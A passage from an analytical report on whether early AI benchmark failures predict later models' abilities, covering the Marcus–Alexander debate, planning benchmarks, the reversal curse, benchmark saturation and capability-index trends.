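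The partial measure has to stay close to the task. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to rank seven weak models by how well each predicted the text of the correct solutions. On AIME, the ranking agreed only loosely with the models' true order, and on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, it did slightly worse than chance. Scores with hints gave better rankings from very few attempts. But hints require a correct worked solution to each problem, which is hard to get for tasks that few people can do.

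## Failures that were said to be permanent

Grading the steps of an old model's work helps with forecasting only if models can improve at the task. Some critics have argued that models can't improve at certain tasks, because the failures follow from how the models are built. If so, every later model of the same kind will also fail at those tasks, however much better it does on other tests.

Critics who call a failure permanent point to a feature that all models of a given kind share, such as learning only by predicting the next word. They claim that this feature rules out a capability and that later models will keep the feature. Either claim can be wrong. A failed test alone supports neither, because it doesn't show why the model failed.

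### Marcus, Alexander and the repaired examples

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known argument of this kind. In January 2020 he published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, had continued badly. When a prompt described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It completed another prompt by saying that a person who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of the idea that a machine can learn to understand the world from text with nothing built in. He concluded that the idea had so far failed and that it was time to "consider investing in different approaches". That August, he and Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review.

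In June 2022, Scott Alexander tried some of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 and reported the results in *My Bet*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. By his count, the model correctly answered between five and seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks, and four and a half of six that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander kept Marcus's wording but also tried a similar example each time, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published ones.

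Some of the remaining failures were arguably caused by the prompt. The new model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander pointed out that Americans don't usually tell each other, in English, that they are fluent in English. When he asked for the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model answered "English".

Alexander concluded that these models might lack something people have, as Marcus claimed, but that the listed failures were no evidence of it, because a larger model of much the same design corrected them within a year or two. This is a good argument against using the lists as proof of a permanent limit. But Alexander also wrote that "each example" gets corrected, although by his own count between 3.5 and 5.5 of the 15 prompts were still uncorrected.

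In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus agreed that the models had improved but thought this changed little. He argued that the new models had seen more data on how people use words but still had no model of the world, so they would keep failing at physical, social and practical reasoning. He added that OpenAI kept its training data secret and might have included his examples in it. OpenAI had also never given him and Davis proper access to GPT-3, so they had used borrowed accounts and could form only "a pretty good hunch" from each example.

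Davis and Marcus then reran their whole set of tests in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022). GPT-3 had passed 71 of 157 tests (45%) in 2020, and the newer version passed 40 of 80 (50%). The newer version gave fewer bizarre answers, but it missed some questions that the old one had answered correctly. When asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, the old version correctly answered seven and the new one answered five.

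They also objected that Alexander had tested only prompts the old model had failed, so he could find improvements but not new failures. GPT-3's answers also vary from run to run, which adds to this bias because the old model would probably have got some of those prompts right on a second try.

The full set is the fairer test, but it was too small to measure the change precisely. If we treat the tests as independent, the five-point gain has a standard error of about seven points, so the true change could be anything from a modest decline to a gain of nearly 20 points. The marking was also strict. An otherwise fine answer about how to eat soup without a spoon counted as a failure because it suggested asking for a fork.

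In 2023 a LessWrong post, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, reported that GPT-4 had answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's post correctly. A model with 80% accuracy would do that only about 4% of the time, so this was a real change on those prompts. The post did not cover the rest of the prompts in Davis and Marcus's set, so it couldn't show whether GPT-4 had become worse on any of them.

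Marcus had offered to bet that he and Davis would still find many failures within a day of getting GPT-4. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined because he expected the same. Marcus and Alexander disagreed about whether such failures show that something is missing from the model. Alexander asked a five-year-old the same questions as GPT-3, and the child got 73% right while GPT-3 got 63%. Nobody thinks a five-year-old lacks a part of the brain that adults have. One child is a tiny sample, but the example shows that silly mistakes can come from an ability that is weak rather than absent.

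In the discussion of GPT-4's answers, a commenter suggested a better test. If some class of problems will stay hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark of them that successive models fail. Marcus had named the classes but hadn't said what score on which problems would prove him wrong, so he could count any new failure in favour of his view without having to count the repaired ones against it.

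A later comment on Astral Codex Ten, apparently by Marcus, narrows his 2022 claim to the idea that more training data alone would not solve reasoning or hallucination (the invention of facts). Today's reasoning models don't clearly refute this narrower claim, because developers trained them with rewards for correct answers as well as with more text.

### The bet on pictures

Alexander and a reader called Vitor agreed in advance on the terms of their dispute over image generators. In 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected a few months of research to fix such mistakes. Vitor replied that the mistakes came from the lack of "an actual internal world model" and that fixing them properly might be as hard as building general AI.

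They bet $100 on five prompts, including a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The best model available on 1 June 2025 would make ten images for each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least three prompts had one image that was right in every detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* follows the scores over the three years:

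| Date | Model | Prompts right | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Graders at the data company Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Edwin Chen of Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern Branwen |

Alexander claimed victory in September 2022, counting three prompts as successes where the graders counted only one, and then agreed to wait. The problem turned out to be easier than Vitor had thought, though it took longer to solve than Alexander had thought. Someone who used the 2022 failures to judge later models would have been roughly right for two years but badly wrong after three.

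The rules were generous, because a model that gets a prompt right in only 10% of its images has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. That no longer mattered by 2025, when the winning images all came on the first try. But ChatGPT 4o still failed a longer prompt with more parts, which asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven holding a key.

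### Planning with blocks

In a Blocksworld puzzle, the solver is given some stacks of blocks and must list the moves, one block at a time, that produce a different arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld disguises the puzzle by renaming the actions and relations, so the logic stays the same but the words no longer suggest blocks. Conventional planning programs do equally well on both.

A revision of *PlanBench* (2022), the benchmark that made these puzzles a standard test, found that even GPT-4 failed most of the Blocksworld test cases. The benchmark's creators thought that language models were roughly retrieving plans they had seen rather than working them out. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) described progress since GPT-3 as surprisingly slow until OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, made a very large jump, though it was still far from a perfect score.

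Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran the most thorough retest in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which has since been updated with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including Blocksworld, and checked every plan with a validation program. The models had no tools. PlanBench's Blocksworld puzzles have at most five blocks and need at most 16 moves, but some of the new ones have hundreds of blocks and need over a thousand moves. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced every name with a random string.

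| Solver | Standard tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a prize-winning planning program | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 solved none of the disguised tasks. That would have looked like excellent evidence of a structural limit, but GPT-5 solved 152 of them. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's reasoning training is the likely cause of the improvement.

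Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, without their original names, and never recognised the other four. Removing the names led it to solve seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

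Some fairly cheap models now find PlanBench's original puzzles easy. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini-3-flash scored 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld with no outside help. Such models no longer show the failure that researchers reported in 2022, except on much larger tasks.

Whether this refutes the original claim depends on what counts as a language model. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the group that created PlanBench, treats o1 as a new kind of system, an "approximate reasoner", and earlier models as "approximate retrievers". A 2025 LessWrong post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, describes reasoning models as still fundamentally language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning. On the first view, the claim was true of older models and doesn't apply to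 newer ones. On either view, anyone who used the claim to predict what the models of 2025 would do was wrong.

### Altered word problems and long puzzles

Apple researchers claimed twice more that language models have a structural limit. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned school arithmetic problems from GSM8K into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Models generally scored lower on the altered problems. Another version added a remark that sounds relevant but isn't, for example that some of the kiwis a boy picked were smaller than average. Many models then subtracted the small kiwis. The researchers proposed that language models fail because they copy reasoning steps from their training data and don't reason logically.

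Changing the numbers in a problem is a good test of whether a model has memorised the answer. A model that had only done that would fail nearly all of the altered problems, whereas one whose score falls from 95% to 90% must be working most of them out. The strongest models of 2024 lost little when only the numbers changed, so the broad version of the claim was doubtful from the start.

The useless remark is harder to interpret. School problems rarely contain irrelevant facts, so a model, like a pupil, may reasonably guess that the small kiwis aren't meant to count. Telling the model that some information may be irrelevant would help distinguish this guess from an inability to judge relevance. The 2024 scores can't show how often 2026 models still make the mistake. But the planning results are some evidence against the proposed cause, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer tasks when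 random strings replaced every familiar name.

*The Illusion of Thinking*, which Apple published in June 2025, tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Models solved the small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, and giving them the algorithm didn't help. The researchers took this as a sign of a basic limit on how far such models can reason.

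Critics replied within days. The best-known response, Alex Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the puzzles were impossible. In the river-crossing puzzle, six or more pairs can't cross under the rules in a boat that holds three, so a score of zero on those versions doesn't measure the models' ability. The Tower of Hanoi has a solution at every size, but with n discs it takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten discs need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767, which may be more than a model is allowed to write. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves, models produced one.

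All-or-nothing scoring could also explain a sudden collapse, even if the model's reasoning doesn't change as the puzzle grows. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its mistakes are independent and never corrected, it solves the puzzle 77% of the time with eight discs, 36% of the time with ten and 2% of the time with twelve.

These replies don't fully answer Apple's paper. Writing a program shows that the model knows the method, but Apple was testing whether it could carry the method out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi with five discs in 31 moves but failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle with three pairs that takes only 11. Neither length nor impossibility explains that failure. The model may have done better on the Tower of Hanoi because it is a standard exercise in programming courses and therefore more familiar.

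Later results weaken the claim about length, though they don't show how far the limit has moved. In Corrêa and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 steps without tools, which is more steps than the Tower of Hanoi needs with ten discs. The plan was for an elevator-scheduling task with a repetitive pattern, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 would solve Apple's puzzles at every size. La Malfa and colleagues report solving hard versions of the Tower of Hanoi, but their system passes the puzzle to a planning program, so the result doesn't answer Apple's question of whether a model can solve it by itself.

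### The reversal curse

The claim that models can't reverse the facts they learn in training has held up much better. A model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" may be unable to answer "Who was the first woman to travel to space?" *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented facts about invented people, with 30 phrasings of each fact. When the training sentences put the description first, GPT-3 gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name 0.1% of the time.

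A score of almost zero can hide progress, so the researchers also looked at probabilities. For facts the model had learned name first, they gave it the description and measured the probability it assigned to the right name. That probability was no higher than for a random name from the list. This held for four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, so making the model 500 times larger hadn't helped. Different training settings, more data and examples of other facts in both orders didn't help either.

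Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those parents' names, it could name the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which facts appeared in GPT-4's training data, or in which order.

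"The Reversal Curse" proposed that models trained on "A is B" fail to infer "B is A" because of how they learn. Training on "A is B" adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts B better from A, but doesn't reward predicting A from B. This explanation applies only to facts stored in the parameters. A model that has "A is B" in its prompt can easily reverse it.

Other researchers then changed the part of training that supposedly caused the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on reversed facts for GLM, a model with a different training objective, on a task where Llama scored 0%. Fine-tuning Llama with a modified method raised its score by about 70 points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, also had success training models on text in both directions. They explain that even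 trillions of tokens of ordinary text don't solve the problem, because most facts appear rarely and a rare fact may never appear in the other order.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) support the same explanation in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They found that models learn the reverse direction only if training makes them predict the entity that would otherwise serve only as the cue. Even then, the models seem to store the two directions separately, so they have probably learned two facts where a person would learn one.

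*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines models that learn by filling in hidden words instead of always predicting the next one. It also warns that swapping A and B in "A is B" doesn't always make a fair test, because the swapped sentence may not follow from the original. For example, "the city is Paris" does not follow from "Paris is a city."

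The failure has therefore persisted in models that are still trained in the way that causes it. Today's chatbots may not fail such questions often, because a fact may have appeared in both orders in their training text, or they may look it up and read it in the prompt. A test of the newest model on celebrities' parents would mostly measure how often its training text mentions them, so a high score would not show that the curse had gone.

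### Other weaknesses that have lasted

Every model that could solve planning tasks has solved fewer of them when the meaningful names in the tasks were disguised. The number solved fell by 100% for GPT-4.1, 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Planning programs solve just as many, because the disguise doesn't change the logic. So far, all of these models have depended on meaningful names to some degree, but a forecast that the dependence would stay as large as GPT-4.1's would have been far off.

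The models also remain well behind the specialised programs at some kinds of planning. In Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a maze and can get them permanently stuck, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Rovers, which involves planning work for exploration vehicles, the figures were 16 and 31. The three Gemini Pro models improved steadily on both (from 11 to 14 to 15 in Sokoban, and from 6 to 11 to 16 in Rovers), so these weaknesses seem to be slowly shrinking rather than fixed. The tests accepted any valid plan. Finding the shortest one is harder, and Corrêa and colleagues say conventional planners still have a decisive advantage there.

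Models also still produce plans that are mostly right but contain errors. *PlanningBench* (2026) generates realistic planning tasks and checks the answers automatically. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting came first, averaging 92.35 with partial credit but only 63.17 when the whole plan had to be correct. That was only about five points above its score of 58.09 for complete plans at the medium setting. When it failed, the model had usually understood the task but produced a plan whose parts conflicted.

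The colour-naming failure in the Stroop test also persisted from GPT-4o to GPT-5. Like the reversal curse, it occurs under a restriction that users don't normally impose.

### General gains, patches and tools

A new model may pass a test that an old one failed because it is better at that kind of task, because its developer trained it on the published examples, or because it has a new tool. Getting better at the kind of task should carry over to similar tasks. Training on the published examples may not help beyond those examples, and a tool helps only while the model has access to it.

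Fresh variants help to tell them apart. The tester writes new problems of the same type and difficulty, then runs them with and without tools:

| Cause of the repair | Published examples, no tools | New variants, no tools | New variants, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| General gain | pass | pass | pass |
| Training on the published examples | pass | fail | fail |
| Added tool | fail | fail | pass |

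The old model should be tested on the new variants too. If it passes, the variants are easier than the originals, and the new model's success on them proves little.

When GPT-4 passed Marcus's prompts, one commenter on LessWrong strongly suspected that OpenAI had trained it on them. Another doubted that just having the blog posts in the training data would help, since they quoted GPT-3's bad answers and not better ones. Someone else rephrased a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did equally well. This suggests a general improvement, but the sample was very small. Marcus complained that as long as OpenAI kept the training data secret, nobody could explain GPT-4's successes or predict its failures.

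The reversal curse shows how a later model could get a published example right and still have the same general weakness. When the researchers published the question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son with its answer, they put that fact on the internet in the order that had been missing, with the mother named first. If their explanation is right, a later model trained on those pages could name Tom Cruise as her son and still fail on similar questions about less famous families. A tester would need newly invented facts to check whether the weakness remained.

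La Malfa and colleagues show how much an added tool can improve a model's results. GPT-5.4 alone solved 33.3% of the Mystery Blocksworld puzzles, but it solved all of them when it only had to translate each puzzle into a formal language and a planning program found the moves. On a disguised delivery task, the same change raised its score from 7.3% to 100%. The planning program made almost no difference for Gemini-3-flash, which already scored about 97% on both.

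The system as a whole can do these tasks, which is what matters to someone who needs a plan. But GPT-5.4's 100% isn't evidence against the claim that language models can't plan by themselves, while Gemini-3-flash's 97.0% is. GPT-5.4's own low score isn't strong evidence for the claim either, because the model may have been run with too little reasoning. The older GPT-5 solved 152 disguised tasks from a much harder set.

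New variants rule out memorised answers, but they can't rule out heavy practice on the same type of problem. A program that generates test puzzles can also generate training puzzles, and *PlanningBench* uses its program for both. It therefore also tests the trained models on other planning benchmarks. Success on unfamiliar planning tasks is needed to show that a model has become better at planning, and not just at one type of puzzle such as Blocksworld.

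### What made a structural claim hold up

The claim that language models can't reverse facts was much narrower than the claim that they can't plan or don't understand the world. It applied only when a fact appeared in one order in the training data, and not when the fact was in the prompt. It could therefore be proved wrong, and a model's success at some other task didn't count against it.

It also rested on an explanation that others could test by changing the supposed cause. Using more text and larger models did not remove the failure, but rewarding models for predicting in the other direction did. PlanBench and GSM-Symbolic inferred causes mainly from the failures themselves, so little evidence remained for their explanations once newer models passed the tests.

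The evidence from before the repair also differed. GPT-3 models across a 500-fold range of sizes showed no trace of the right name, even in their probabilities. GPT-4.1, however, already solved 20 of the standard planning tasks while failing all the disguised ones, and image generators already drew the right objects in the wrong arrangement. Partial success like this suggests a weak ability that a better model may well strengthen.

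Even a correct explanation of a failure applies only to models that still have the feature that causes it. Berglund and colleagues' account gives no reason to expect the failure in a model that learns to predict words in both directions. Once researchers have identified a cause this precisely, developers also know what to change, and whether they change it may depend on how much trouble the failure causes their users.

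## How fast scores on frontier benchmarks change

Researchers have traced few failures to a cause as precisely as they did with the reversal curse. For most others, a reader has to judge from how fast models have improved since the test. Four benchmarks on which the leading models did badly at first give an idea of the pace:

| Benchmark | Early best score | Latest best score | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
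| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | Epoch AI corrected the problems in June 2026 and cut the set from 50 to 43 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (September 2026) | The latest score is the developer's own figure |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | Both scores exclude the developers' own memory features, with which the latest is 99.9% |
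| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions only | 13.4% (early 2025) | 61.4% (September 2026) | Scores that include picture questions or tools form separate series |

OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* lists the benchmarks in the model's launch charts, and none of these four is among them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* also gives scores only from other tests for Anthropic's Fable 5.2, another newer model. Companies have little reason to advertise a test on which an earlier model had already scored close to the maximum.

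The early FrontierMath figure comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the latest figure to 98%. The June correction prevents an exact comparison. But even if the best model of July 2025 had solved all 19 faulty problems and received no credit for them, its true score would have been only about 43%, so the correction can't explain most of the rise.

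Much of the gain came in 2026. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% early in the year. The company's Fable 5 reached 88% in June.

In November 2025, the best AI model solved just under half of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports scores of 17.6% for GPT-5.1, 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 45.1% for Gemini's Deep Think version. Three months later, the best score was 84.6%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 90.4% for that model in July, and OpenAI reported a score of 95.0% in September. The rise from 84.6% to 95.0% was smaller than the earlier gain, but it cut the share of puzzles failed by about two thirds.

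Scores rose most steeply on ARC-AGI-3. The best score was about 0.5% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. Backlist's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) records that Opus 4.8 led with 1.5% on 1 June. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month, and Astra reached 62.7% in September. A straight line through the March and June scores would have predicted about 3% for September, and a constant growth rate would have predicted about 7%.

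### When a benchmark stops separating models

Benchmarks can become useless for comparing models soon after they come out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured how common this is. They distinguish saturation, where the top models' scores no longer separate them and are close to the benchmark's ceiling, from stagnation, where the scores are just as hard to tell apart but still far from the ceiling.

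The researchers found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They also searched for widely cited benchmarks, dropped any that had pictures, unclear scoring or poor leaderboards, and added some to fill gaps, which left 60. A team of 23 researchers then recorded properties such as each benchmark's age, its size and whether its questions were public.

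Their saturation index compares the best model's score with the fifth-best model's. For a benchmark with n questions, they calculate

standard error of a score s = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ combined standard error of the two

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The combined standard error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. If the five models are tied, R is zero and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the error, the index falls towards zero.

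Suppose the best model scores 90% on a benchmark of 2,500 questions and the fifth-best scores 86%. The index uses the square root of the number of questions, here 50, as the sample size, so the standard errors are 4.2 and 4.9 points, or 6.5 combined. R is the 4-point gap divided by 6.5, or about 0.62, which gives an index of 0.68. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and at least 0.9 very high, so this benchmark is just below the threshold for high.

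By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. But the figure depends a good deal on the formula. An ordinary standard error divides by n, but the researchers divided by √n so that a few very large benchmarks wouldn't get tiny errors. In the example above, dividing by n would lower the index almost to zero, while ignoring the number of questions would raise it to 0.99.

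When the researchers tried both alternatives, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.88, but only 18% and 23% stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that about half of all benchmarks are saturated.

The index also doesn't account for the highest achievable score. Akhtar and colleagues had no independent estimate of it, so they used the best score so far. If the top five models in the example scored between 16% and 20% instead, the index would be 0.76, which counts as high saturation even though the best model would still fail four fifths of the questions. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore be stagnant rather than saturated.

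A benchmark can also have a low index when its top score is near the maximum. Vellum reproduces FrontierMath Tier 4 scores of 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for both Fable 5.1 and Fable 5, and 73.2% for Opus 5, and GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. If those were the top five scores, the index would be only 0.17 because the models are far apart. Yet the benchmark has almost no room left to show that a successor is better than Astra.

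### Age, secrecy and the benchmarks that last

Among benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months. The average index rose from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.52 in the middle one and 0.60 in the oldest. According to the paper's abstract, saturation increases with age, but this trend was not statistically significant. If the three groups had about 20 benchmarks each, the 11.6-point difference between youngest and oldest would have a standard error of about 16 points.

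The evidence for an effect of age was stronger in a regression that also included the other properties. Age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects in that regression. The effect of the number of questions comes partly from the formula, which gives benchmarks with more questions smaller errors and therefore a lower index.

The figure for young benchmarks matters more than the trend for interpreting old test results. More than two in five of them had stopped distinguishing between the top models within two years, so early failures on such a test may be a poor guide to how current models perform on it.

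Keeping the questions secret gave no visible protection against saturation, even though a model can't memorise questions it has never seen. This shows that secrecy doesn't guarantee protection, but the sample was too small to show whether it helps. There were only four private benchmarks, against 56 public ones. Even if secrecy cut the rate of saturation from 48% to 24%, two or more of the four would still be saturated about a quarter of the time.

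Akhtar and colleagues also found no meaningful difference in saturation between multiple-choice benchmarks and those with open answers. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks built by experts seemed to last longer than others of a similar age. Such findings can become outdated quickly, since ARC-AGI was one of the examples and by July 2026 Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on its first version and 90.4% on its second.

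### Why a flat line at a low score is weak evidence of a limit

In the spring of 2026, leading models from competing companies all scored about 1% on ARC-AGI-3. Such uniformly low scores can make the whole approach seem to have reached its limit.

Competing companies build their models in similar ways, so the models' failures are not independent. If they all lack the same kind of training, they will all fail, and a new method can then raise their scores one after another. Akhtar and colleagues note that some benchmarks began to separate models again after such changes, such as the introduction of reasoning models and tools. The top models can also look alike because the test has too few questions, contains errors, or gives no credit for partial progress. An outdated answer key can have the same effect. *Time Waits for No Benchmark* compared five widely used benchmarks with 10 models and with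 current facts, and found that the benchmarks no longer matched either.

To study the models' failures for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize downloaded the records of every public game the two models had played, wrote out a winning strategy for each game, and had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with it. This is much better than relying on a score, and the resulting description of those two models may well be accurate, but it couldn't show how long the failures would last. Opus 4.7's successor, Opus 4.8, scored only 1.5%, but ARC Prize noticed that it treated the games as systems of objects, whereas Opus 4.7 had treated them as pictures.

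Scores stayed low partly because of how testers ran the models. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness that makes the model write the rules of a game as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. They report 99% on the public games with Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed any game that scored below 80, and the better score counted. ARC Prize hasn't verified the result, and anyone can study the public games while designing a harness, so scores on the hidden games might be lower. The harness's effect could be much smaller than the gap between 1.5% and 99% and still be very large.

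ARC Prize also wrongly predicted which weakness would last, even though its staff had designed the test and closely watched models fail it. Before the launch, they thought people would remain more efficient than models, because a model that solved a game might still need far more moves to explore it. That prediction held for less than six months. ARC Prize later reported that Astra, using OpenAI's memory features, needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison group was roughly 500 members of the public with no special skill at puzzles.

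### A shelf life of about ten months

Scores on single benchmarks rise too unevenly to give a general rule for when a result is out of date. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is steadier because it combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the frontier ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch's earlier estimate, for the period starting in April 2024, was about 15 points a year.

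How long a test result stays current also depends on the size of a model generation. GPT-4.5 has an ECI of 137.6 and GPT-5 has 150, a difference of about 12 points. The frontier takes 10.3 months to gain 12 points at a rate of 14 points a year, and 9.6 months at 15 points a year. A test of a frontier model therefore falls about one generation behind in ten months.

Epoch's scores make it possible to check this against what happened. For each reasoning model that set a record and had fallen at least 12 points behind by mid-August 2026, the table gives the first model to open up that gap:

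| Model | Released | ECI | First model at least 12 points ahead | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | GPT-5 | 11 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 11 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 12 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Claude Fable 5 | 10 |
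| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 8 |

The gaps average a little under eleven months, and they vary partly because the frontier moves in jumps. No model released between 9 June and mid-August 2026 beat Fable 5's 162.5, although Epoch's trend line rose by two and a half points in that time. Astra then scored 167 in September, according to Epoch's page on that model, putting the frontier slightly above the trend line. Gemini 3 Pro had set a record of 153.1 in November 2025, and less than ten months later it was about 14 points behind.

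The 12-point step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 is only one possible size for a generation. GPT-4.5 was behind the frontier when it came out, since o1, released two months earlier, scored higher. Counting from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gives a step of 24 points and a shelf life of about 20 months. An older Epoch AI page on the index puts the average yearly gain at about 12 points, which would give a 12-point generation a shelf life of a year, but that average includes slower years. Among models without reasoning training, the frontier rose by only 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, so in 2023 a result could have stayed within one generation for about two years.

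The scores themselves are uncertain too. Epoch's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which is half a generation wide.

The ten months are also counted from a frontier model, and many models are well behind the frontier on the day they come out. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, has an ECI of 143.6, a generation and a half behind the 161.7 that GPT-5.5 Pro had reached two weeks earlier.

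A result older than this may still be true of newer models. But by then the frontier has moved as far as it did from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, so readers need separate evidence to assume that a failure remains.

### Time horizons and where they stop working

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures progress in hours of human work. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against task length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A horizon of one hour means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour.

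METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet at one hour, GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. From 2024 onwards, the horizon doubled every 89 days. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and later estimates put the doubling time closer to four months. In the ten months the ECI takes to rise by a generation, horizons would grow about sixfold if they doubled every four months and about elevenfold if they doubled every 89 days. Epoch AI uses the horizon as one of four measures in its study of whether progress has sped up.

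By the spring of 2026, the newest models had reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. METR estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. Its estimate was about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Locating the 50% point requires tasks both shorter and longer than it, and if a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, the test has none beyond that point.

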